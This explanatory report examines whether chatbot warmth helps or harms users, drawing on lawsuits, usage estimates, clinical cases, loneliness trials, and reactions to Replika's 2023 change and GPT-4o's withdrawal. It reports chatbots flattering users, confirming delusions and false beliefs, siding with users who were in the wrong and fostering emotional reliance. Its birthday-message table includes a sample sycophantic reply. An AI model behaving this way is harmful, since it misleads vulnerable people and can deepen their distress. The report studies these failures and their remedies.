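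It also describes a different fault. Nothing in the lawyers' summary suggests that Habib was attached to ChatGPT or that it flattered him. A company that responded by making its chatbot less friendly could leave the fault in place. Before choosing a remedy, the company has to decide whether the transcript shows sycophancy, encouragement of reliance, a failure to respond to danger or something else.

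Similar harms to several users are hard to interpret. All of the first eight cases involved GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, the month OpenAI released its unusually flattering update. That pattern is worth investigating, but the number of weekly users rose by more than 200 million between March and August, so more users would have died by coincidence. The lawyers also stressed the similarities because they wanted one judge to handle the cases together. A company could check the pattern by measuring how often each version gave dangerous replies per million conversations about suicide.

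A company doesn't need proof of causation to correct a plainly dangerous reply. It needs much better evidence before making a broad change that would leave some other users worse off, because the benefit of that change depends on how much harm the old behavior was causing.

### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of possible psychosis or mania, 0.15% show signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment (*OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*). City AM's *ChatGPT* puts the psychosis and mania group at about 560,000 people, which implies 800 million weekly users. On that basis, each of the other two groups would contain about 1.2 million people. Some people may belong to more than one group.

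OpenAI developed its definitions with mental health experts and looked for the signs in real conversations. At that scale, software must do most of the sorting, which makes rare conditions hard to count accurately. If the software wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000, those errors would come to 0.05% of users, most of the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania. It would also miss people who hid their distress or described it indirectly. The estimates could therefore be too high or too low.

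Even accurate figures would not show how much of the distress ChatGPT had caused. About 1 in 20 American adults say in government surveys that they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them. A rise in the figures could mean that the chatbot was making people's distress worse, or that more people in distress had begun to confide in it.

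The figures also can't be combined with OpenAI's test results to estimate how many people receive a bad reply. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases its models were handling poorly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying them by 1.2 million would probably exaggerate the number of failures.

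In January 2026, Anthropic researchers estimated that about 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude (about 0.08%) had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a false belief. The similarity to OpenAI's 0.07% means little, because Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude's replies might mislead someone, while OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness. Outsiders can't yet compare the two chatbots on either measure.

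### What doctors have reported

Clinical reports can fill some of the gaps left by lawsuits, because doctors can examine a living patient, take a medical history and see what happens when treatment begins. *"You're Not Crazy"*, a 2025 case report by the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat records showed the chatbot had encouraged the belief and reassured her that she wasn't crazy.

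Her case also shows how several possible causes can overlap. She was taking prescription stimulants and had slept very little, and either can contribute to psychosis. Her delusions went away after she was hospitalized and given antipsychotic medication. They returned three months later, but by then she had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulants, and she was still using chatbots heavily. Drug-safety reviewers look for recurrences like this, but hers doesn't show which of these factors mattered most.

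One of the lawsuits filed in October 2026 has a similar theme. Tech Justice Law says that Mariah Hill developed psychosis after ChatGPT exploited her wish to communicate with a loved one who had died. Two independent accounts of the same kind of delusion are better evidence than one, but grief was common in delusions long before chatbots, so the resemblance could come from the illness as much as from the technology.

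Single cases can't show how common such episodes are. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found about 40 patients whose use might have been harmful, most often by making delusions worse. That count is a minimum, because doctors rarely asked about chatbots and could record only what patients told them. It also can't be used to estimate the risk to ordinary users, since everyone in the records was already receiving psychiatric care. The clinical evidence establishes that chatbots sometimes reinforce delusions in people who are becoming ill, but how often they make a healthy person ill is still unknown.

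### Who goes uncounted

A lawsuit requires someone who knows about the conversations, blames them and can find a lawyer. When a person who lived alone dies, there may be nobody to look through their phone. Others may have deleted their chats, or their families may prefer privacy to a trial. People with lesser harms are even less likely to sue. Someone who gradually stopped seeing friends because ChatGPT was easier company has little to sue over, and may not regard it as a harm.

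Drug regulators have the same difficulty, because doctors and patients report only a small share of side effects. Publicity brings in more reports even if the drug has become no more dangerous. It may have had a similar effect on chatbot lawsuits. The first suit against OpenAI received wide coverage, and within three months the lawyers behind the November cases said they were investigating dozens of other potential claimants. The growth in lawsuits could reflect more harm, more users, greater awareness or more lawyers looking for clients, and nobody can distinguish these explanations by counting filings.

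The people a chatbot has helped are missing from the public record too. Someone who called a hotline because ChatGPT suggested it, or who felt able to hold on until morning because of a conversation with it, has no reason to sue and may never tell anyone. The same reply might have comforted one person and harmed another, and only the harm would become public. OpenAI has records of both kinds of conversation, but they rarely show whether the person went on to get help.

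A company could reduce this bias by drawing a random sample of conversations in which users mention suicide and having independent clinicians read them, with privacy protections. The clinicians could count both the replies that encouraged people to seek help and those that put them in danger. They would still not know what happened to most users, but their sample would not depend on who had died, who had sued or which cases had reached the news.

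## Estimating what warmth gives users and what they lose without it

Clinicians could estimate how often a chatbot replies badly by reading a random sample of its conversations, but this wouldn't show what users would lose if the chatbot became less warm. Estimating that loss means separating three questions that public arguments often treat as one: whether talking to a chatbot helps people, whether warmth adds to that help, and whether taking warmth away hurts. The answers can differ, since a chatbot might help through advice that would work just as well in a neutral tone, and losing a warm chatbot might hurt someone it had never helped.

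### Whether talking to a chatbot helps

Chatbots built as treatment have the best evidence of benefit. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot immediately, and the rest went on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvements in symptoms among the 106 people who used it. These users also said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional.

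A waiting list is a weak comparison, however. People on it get no attention and know that help will come later, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot's replies and how much from hope and a daily routine. The result also may not apply to ChatGPT. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists the researchers' explanations for Therabot's success: it drew on established psychotherapies, it was available at any hour, and it could hold a natural, personal conversation. ChatGPT shares the last two features but was not designed around a course of therapy.

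Companion apps, which offer an artificial character to befriend, are meant to relieve loneliness rather than treat illness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues tested whether they do. According to a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based assistant did. It helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, but the relief was temporary.

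A longer experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), summarized in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, was less encouraging. They assigned 296 first-semester university students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a chatbot designed to be supportive, text a randomly chosen fellow student, or write a short journal entry. Loneliness fell most among those who texted another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

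The two results differ on journaling and strangers, probably because they cover different lengths of time. A chat can lift someone's mood for an evening without making them less lonely two weeks later, while a fellow student can become a friend within those two weeks. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist who worked on the student experiment, told the association that feeling good in the moment is the easy thing to test.

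*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. For three weeks, 183 people spent at least 10 minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. A trial of this size would probably miss anything smaller than a moderate effect. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but that measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike.

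In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Three percent, or about 30 people, reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts.

These reports deserve to be taken as seriously as the lawsuits, and they have a similar weakness. The researchers had no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often pass without help from a chatbot. A survey of users also tends to miss students who quit the app because it upset them. The users were lonelier than typical students but felt well supported by other people, so some may have recovered with help from friends or family and credited Replika. Some users believe a chatbot kept them safe, but we can't tell from the survey how many would have come to harm without it.

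### Heavy use and loneliness over time

The largest of these experiments gives more reason for concern. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, studied 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments significantly changed loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. The study's most quoted result is correlational. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

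The researchers didn't assign anyone to use the chatbot more, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for someone who lost a friend in the second week and began chatting more as a result. Participants were slightly less lonely on average at the end, but this is weak evidence of benefit, because people who are unusually lonely when a study begins often feel better later whatever they do, and the study had no group without a chatbot for comparison.

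Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year to see whether loneliness precedes or follows the use of chatbots for company. People who felt more emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company, and people who increased such use felt more isolated four months later. If both patterns hold, isolation and chatbot use may reinforce each other. But the finding that chatbot use predicts isolation rests on a single survey question, and chatbot use did not predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

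A study of companion users points the same way, but the effect is tiny. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app whose characters range from fictional heroes to romantic partners, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at first tended to continue, and continued intensive use was associated with lower well-being. The researchers attribute most of this link to less time spent with other people in person. They estimate that someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later because of continued use.

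The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside well-being and current chatbot use. Some users may therefore have turned to a chatbot because they had already lost in-person contact. The 63% dropout rate adds doubt, although most of the people who dropped out had left the website where the researchers recruited them.

Averages can also hide opposite effects in different people. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, found that older people who used chatbots for company were less lonely, especially those with few human connections. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. The findings conflict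 for the people a company would most want to protect. Differences in age, country or app could explain this, and the Guangzhou survey covers only one point in time, so it can't show cause and effect. It also found that among people who used chatbots for company, those who depended on them more were lonelier, which fits the distinction between using a warm chatbot and relying on it emotionally.

One social benefit does have experimental support. Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with a chatbot, and the other half talked to a chatbot about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Dunn thinks preparing helped them work out how to begin. A neutral chatbot might help equally well.

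### Whether warmth adds to the help

We can't tell how much warmth contributed to the benefits described so far, because the chatbots differed from the alternatives in many ways at once. The comparison between a companion and a task-based assistant comes closest to isolating its effect. The companion relieved loneliness more, and the researchers attribute this to users feeling heard. They had expected feeling heard to matter more than how capably the chatbot managed the conversation.

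But an assistant built for tasks may not discuss personal subjects at all, so the gap could reflect what the chatbots talked about as well as how they said it. Users also may not need much affection to feel heard, since a reply that accurately restates their problem and asks a sensible question can make them feel understood without claiming to care. If so, a company could remove endearments and declarations of love while keeping much of what helps.

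Fang and colleagues tested two chatbot voices, instructing one to be engaging and the other to be neutral and professional. The voice made no significant difference to loneliness or dependence, but it did change what the chatbot said. Software classified 43% of the engaging voice's messages as empathetic, compared with 29% of the neutral voice's. The neutral voice failed to offer support in 12.6% of messages, compared with 8.3% for the engaging voice.

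With the neutral voice, the chatbot was also slightly more likely to overlook a user's distress and not suggest contacting another person (4.2% of messages, compared with 3.3%). The difference is only about 9 messages in 1,000, and the researchers present this analysis as exploratory. It still shows how a cooler style could do unintended damage, because a chatbot told to sound professional may give less attention to feelings, including those that should prompt it to recommend help.

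Evidence suggests that warmth makes conversations more pleasant, but studies haven't yet linked it to lasting improvement. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) directly varied warmth in a large trial and found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*).

### What happened when Replika changed

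Replika's sudden change in 2023 is the best-studied example of whether removing warmth hurts users. On February 3, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company then removed erotic role play for users worldwide without warning. Characters that had taken part in it now replied, "let's change the subject." Some users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let users who had joined before February restore the old version.

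De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the change, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive posts from about 24 to 60. The researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023, so a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain the rise.

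Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%). At the earlier rate, there would have been about 13, so the increase is about 50 posts, on forums for an app with roughly 2.5 million users. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression. Of these, 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, and 32 of the 34 linked those struggles to the changes in Replika.

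The timing makes it very likely that the change upset these users. It is harder to say how much of the upset came from lost warmth, because Replika had withdrawn a sexual feature that people were paying for. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, a much larger increase than in posts about mental health. The researchers also acknowledge that the forum data can't establish causation.

They therefore ran an experiment with 320 people who used companion apps. Each imagined an update and rated how much they would mourn the original companion on a 100-point scale. The average was 8 among those who imagined no change in its behavior, and 51 among those who imagined that it had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. The average was 39 when the companion became cold but they could return to the earlier version.

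These ratings are predictions, and people often overestimate how long a loss will upset them. The scenario was also much harsher than most updates, since a chatbot can become less warm without rejecting anyone. In a similar experiment, even an update that only improved the companion's grasp of language raised mourning from 14 to 21. Some of the distress after a real update may therefore come from the change itself, whether it is for better or worse.

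### What users wrote about losing GPT-4o

The protest over GPT-4o is closer to the decision companies now face because it concerned a general-purpose chatbot. It began under the hashtag #keep4o in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced the model, and grew again when the company withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts.

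Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship with it, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count under two headings. Anger at being denied a choice was nearly as common as praise for GPT-4o's manner, and losing any popular feature might have caused the same anger.

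Complaints about coldness were also mixed with complaints about competence. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English posts, includes one user who "cried all morning" and another who found that GPT-5 struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of reactions on Reddit, quotes a writer who complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story. Another user felt better after finding older models still available in the settings.

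The newer models may not have been less empathetic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and concluded that something other than empathy had changed. Users may have been reacting to unfamiliar phrasing or to the loss of a particular character. If so, restoring a warmer tone might not bring back what they missed.

Posts like these can show that some people were badly hurt, how they understood the loss, and whether complaints jumped on a particular date. They can also alert a company to uses it hadn't considered. But they can't show how common the harm was. The 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o each day would be roughly 800,000 people out of 800 million, so Wu's 6,270 accounts would be less than 1% of them. The others may have been indifferent, relieved or too upset to post. Lai also points out that people write posts for an audience and may heighten their grief or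 outrage.

Collecting more studies doesn't remove this bias if they all focus on grief. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, searched 977 articles for research on what happens when a companion changes or disappears. They found 14 studies, in which users reported distress, depressive symptoms, isolation and grief. But they included only studies on emotional dependence or grief, so their review can't show how many users simply adjusted. They present their conclusion as preliminary and say only that a change or loss "may be linked" to such effects.

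### Two readings of distress

Suppose a man cries every night for a week after an update makes his chatbot colder. The company may have taken away something valuable to him. Or he may have come to rely on the chatbot in a way that was already harming him, and his crying resembles withdrawal from a habit. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* describes both possibilities, grief at losing a source of support and symptoms like those of a behavioral addiction.

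His distress is real under either reading, and a company should try to reduce it, but its intensity can't show which reading is correct. Patients who stop an antidepressant suddenly can feel ill for a while whether or not the drug was helping, so doctors don't treat those symptoms as proof that it worked.

Better evidence would come from following users before and after a change and comparing them with similar people whose chatbot stayed the same. The two readings predict different results:

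| What to measure | If warmth was helping | If reliance was doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being before the change, compared with similar people who did not have a warm chatbot | Better | No better, or worse |
| Enjoyment and feeling understood as use continues | Hold steady or grow | Fade while the wish to continue grows |
| Daily life several months after the change | Worse than for people who kept the warm version | As good or better, after a difficult start |
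| Time with other people after the change | The same or less | More |

People who lost the warm version need to be compared with people who kept it, because most people eventually recover from losing something good. If a widow is coping well after two years, that doesn't show her marriage was bad for her. Recovery suggests harmful reliance only if the people who lost the warm version end up better off than those who kept it. The effects will also differ from person to person, and warmth may have both helped and harmed the same person, for example by comforting them at night but keeping them from calling a friend.

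Researchers have little of this evidence so far. Kirk and colleagues found that people's liking for a warmer chatbot faded over a month while their sadness at ending conversations grew, which fits the second reading better than the first. But their volunteers talked to it for a few minutes each weekday and may not resemble someone who has confided in GPT-4o for a year. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 108 participants stopped using chatbots during the year, but people who choose to quit differ from those whose chatbot changes without their consent.

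If users' lives had improved when Replika restored their old companions, that would have supported the first reading. But De Freitas and colleagues' forum data end in February, a month too early to show whether this happened.

### The possible diffuse costs

A company that wants to estimate the harm of a colder chatbot should look for effects other than grief, because most users will never be upset enough to protest. Users may mention a problem less often or close the app sooner, and the chatbot's replies may leave out a suggestion to call a friend.

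The greatest danger could be that users move to a less safe product. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues describe users who saved their conversations, wrote down their companion's traits and tried to recreate it on another service. The new service may have weak safeguards. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of published research, cites a test in which none of 29 commercially available chatbots gave an adequate response to a crisis. Other users avoid all chatbots instead, and nobody has counted either group. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, perhaps because people who had already found one had less reason to keep protesting.

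The last column of the table rates the evidence that a less warm chatbot would cause each loss, not how serious the loss would be.

| Possible cost | Evidence for it | Reasons for doubt | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less disclosure: users say less about their problems | People felt about 2.5 points more comfortable, on a 100-point scale, sharing personal information with warmer models (Kirk and colleagues). An engaging voice drew out more personal information than a neutral one (Fang and colleagues). | Users expressed their feelings about equally to both voices. Telling a chatbot less could also protect privacy or leave more to tell a friend. | Moderate for a small effect; unknown whether it does harm |
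| Less comfort: conversations relieve loneliness or distress less | A companion relieved loneliness more than a task-based assistant did (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*). | The two differed in more than warmth, and the relief was temporary. | Moderate for brief comfort; weak for lasting well-being |
| Fewer referrals: the chatbot less often suggests contacting someone who could help | A neutral voice more often missed distress and failed to suggest another person, in 4.2% of messages against 3.3% (Fang and colleagues). | Software did the classifying, and nobody checked whether users followed the suggestions. A company could train a cooler chatbot to refer people more often. | Weak |
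| A move to less careful products | Some users rebuild lost companions on other services (Alcívar Ponce and colleagues). | Others give up chatbots altogether. Nobody knows how many people move or how they fare. | Good that it happens; very weak on how often and with what results |
| Distress at the change itself | Negative posts rose sharply after Replika's update, and users expected to mourn a companion that turned cold (De Freitas and colleagues). | The posts came from self-selected users, and the update removed a sexual feature. Few studies followed users for long. | Strong that some users suffer; weak on how many and for how long |

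## Separating warmth from flattery and error

If sycophancy causes most of the harm, and a company can reduce it without making its chatbot colder, then the trade-off between safety and comfort is partly avoidable. Separating warmth from sycophancy is easy in a single reply but much harder in a model that answers millions of people.

### One message answered three ways

Suppose a user writes that her best friend forgot her birthday and that she has been crying all day. She says the friend obviously never cared about her, and that she is going to block the friend's number tonight. A chatbot could answer in any of these ways:

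| Style | Reply |
|---|---|
| Cold | "One missed birthday doesn't show that she never cared. Wait until tomorrow before blocking her, and ask her what happened. Spend this evening with someone if you can." |
| Warm and honest | "I'm so sorry. Being forgotten by someone that close really hurts. I don't think one missed birthday shows that she never cared, though. Could you wait until tomorrow before blocking her, and ask her what happened? And is there someone you could spend this evening with?" |
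| Warm and sycophantic | "I'm so sorry. Being forgotten by someone that close really hurts. You're right, a real friend would have remembered. Blocking her is a brave way to protect yourself, and I'm here to talk all night." |

The cold reply and the honest one contain the same judgment and advice. The two warm replies, the honest and the sycophantic, open with the same sympathy, which isn't sycophantic because the user is hurt. The sycophantic reply goes wrong by accepting her conclusion about the friend on little evidence and praising a decision she may regret. Its offer to talk all night is a separate fault because it encourages emotional reliance, and a company could remove that offer without reducing the flattery.

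The friend may in fact be neglectful, but the chatbot has heard only one side and can't know. It can still reply honestly by claiming no more than the message supports.

### How training produces sycophancy

The usual explanation for sycophancy begins with the human ratings that companies use in training. A scoring program called a reward model learns to predict which of two replies people will prefer, and training favors replies that score highly. If people choose agreeable replies slightly more often, the reward model scores those replies slightly higher, and training pushes the chatbot toward agreement in every conversation.

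People only mildly prefer agreeable replies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences. In one, collected by Anthropic, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, and the rest were ties.

A short calculation shows how training could turn that into a strong habit. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to convert choices into scores, the gap between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Here that is ln(35.5 ÷ 24.9), or about 0.35. Training usually includes a penalty, with a weight called β, for moving too far from the original model. If training runs to its mathematical optimum, then:

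new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of agreement rise about 35-fold, so a model that agreed half the time would agree 97% of the time. Real training seldom reaches the optimum, and real replies differ in much more than whether they agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this kind of amplification and proposes a correction that stops training from increasing agreement while otherwise changing the result as little as possible.

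However, approval may not be the main cause. In the other two collections, preferred replies were more agreeable by 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this preference appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made moral claims that Bhattacharjee and colleagues classed as invalid, voters on a public comparison site favored the more agreeable reply by 23 points, while paid raters in five countries slightly favored the less agreeable one.

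In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage at which sycophancy appears by testing three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. On questions about personal advice and conflicts, sycophancy rose from 41–53% to 75–84% while the models were learning to imitate sample answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training then changed it by no more than 4 points. This puts more of the responsibility on the developers who choose the sample answers. But these models learned from fixed datasets, so the study can't show what happens when a company trains on live ratings from its own users.

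Sycophancy can also increase after training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. A chatbot that remembers its users may therefore flatter them more, even if the company has not changed the model.

### The April 2025 update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the GPT-4o update the company had to withdraw combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

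Before release, the update generally did well on automated tests in areas such as math, coding and personality, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had not explicitly asked its expert testers to look for it. Some of those testers still said the model's behavior felt slightly off.

OpenAI released an update that had good test results, even though a few experts were uneasy about it. The release started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

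The user trial was bound to miss the problem because it measured approval, which OpenAI had partly trained the update to win, so it couldn't distinguish a more helpful chatbot from a more flattering one. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests and would block a release over personality problems even when user trials looked good. It has not published figures for how much sycophancy rose, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

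### Whether training for warmth causes errors

OpenAI was trying to do more than make GPT-4o warmer, so the episode is weak evidence about the effects of warmth itself. Ibrahim and colleagues tested those effects directly by training five models to sound warmer, and all five then gave more wrong answers. They made the training material by having GPT-4o rewrite text from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT.

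Before this training, the models answered between 4% and 35% of questions wrongly, depending on the subject. Afterwards, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. The gap was 12.1 points when users also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

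Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained some models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The first version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), did this with two models, and the published version added GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, which suggests that the warm style caused the errors.

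Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three smaller models on a larger set of similar conversations. They also trained versions on the original, unaltered replies, a comparison that Ibrahim's study lacked. This neutral training often did as much damage as warm training. For example, one model's accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% after either kind of training. They attribute the damage to the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests.

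The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Training on conversations may reduce accuracy whatever their style, and a direct, concise style may restore some of it. Comparing warm models with cold ones would then overstate the harm from warmth. Shi's group also trained on about ten times as many conversations, which could have reduced accuracy further.

Their second experiment is more informative about warmth. They built a new training set from material that resembled the tests. When all the replies in it were warm, accuracy on medical questions and common misconceptions hardly changed, but all three models' scores fell by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether they stick to what they believe under pressure. Warmth need not reduce a model's factual knowledge, but it may make the model less likely to state facts when someone wants to hear something else.

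### What sycophantic replies do to people

An agreeable error matters more if people act on it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions. On Reddit posts where the community judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or criticized it. Half of each kind of reply had a warm, human-like tone, and half had a neutral, machine-like one. People who read an endorsement rated themselves about 2 points higher on a 7-point scale of how right they were, and were 28% less willing to apologize or make amends. Tone had no significant effect on either result.

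In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. Those who talked to the sycophantic version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In the remaining experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human did not protect them.

These results support treating sycophancy and warmth as separate targets, since changing the content affected people's judgment but changing the tone did not. But they probably overstate the harm of ordinary flattery. The study compared endorsement only with disapproval, not with a neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, and some of the people the chatbot endorsed may have been right. The researchers also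 measured intentions immediately after one exchange, so they can't say whether anyone's relationships suffered.

### Attempts to keep the warmth

Telling the model to be warm without being sycophantic is the simplest remedy, but instructions alone have worked poorly. Shi and colleagues tried eight system prompts, including one that explicitly warned against sycophancy, on a test in which users describe their views and the model must choose between two opinions. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user 89% of the time and a small Llama model did so 77% of the time.

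Training data that matched tone to task did no better on this test. The researchers used direct replies for math, professional ones for medicine, warm ones for emotional support, and firm ones when the user pressed for agreement. In the Llama model, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, compared with 23% under the best prompt. The firm examples also taught the model to disagree, so even that small gain may have little to do with tone.

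Another approach adjusts the model's internal activity while it writes. Researchers record the activity behind sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, average each set, and subtract the non-sycophantic average from the sycophantic one. The difference gives a direction for sycophancy, and shifting the activity the opposite way should make the model less sycophantic. But the directions for warmth and sycophancy overlap. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steered an older Llama model away from sycophancy and cut its sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5.

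They then developed a way to adjust each trait without moving the other. With sycophancy at 51.5, warmth recovered to 43, compared with 30 when they combined the two adjustments in the standard way. Warmth was still about a third below its original level. The method can also suppress agreement that users need. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a common form of it made a model less likely to agree with true statements. The model's activity differed between sycophantic agreement and agreement with true statements, so a more precise adjustment may be possible.

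The best results so far come from separating the judgment from the wording. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied receptiveness, or showing that one has understood another person's view while remaining free to disagree. To measure bias, they gave each model the same conflict twice, once as the user told it and once from a neutral point of view, and checked whether it blamed the user less in the user's version.

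When the researchers only told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, it went easier on the user more often than it was harsher, by a margin of 12 cases in every 100. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the margin was 8 in 100. Before this instruction, both models had been very slightly harsher on users. The researchers then had each model reach its verdict first and rewrite the reply receptively afterwards. The replies became substantially more receptive, and neither model favored the user. GPT-5.6 Terra was already highly receptive and close to impartial without these instructions, so at least one commercial model was both on this test.

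But receptiveness is only part of warmth. A chatbot can acknowledge someone's view without expressing affection, and users who want a close companion may not be satisfied with feeling understood. The test also covered only single replies about moral disputes, not months of conversation with someone in distress.

### Whether people value the warmth or the agreement

Even if a company can separate the two, users may not like the result. Friends feel warm partly because they take our side, and the woman whose friend forgot her birthday might well find the sycophantic reply the kindest of the three. If so, removing the agreement also removes some of the warmth, however gentle the wording.

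Cheng's experiments give this objection some support. Participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. A warm tone had no significant effect on either measure. People seemed drawn more to agreement than to friendliness.

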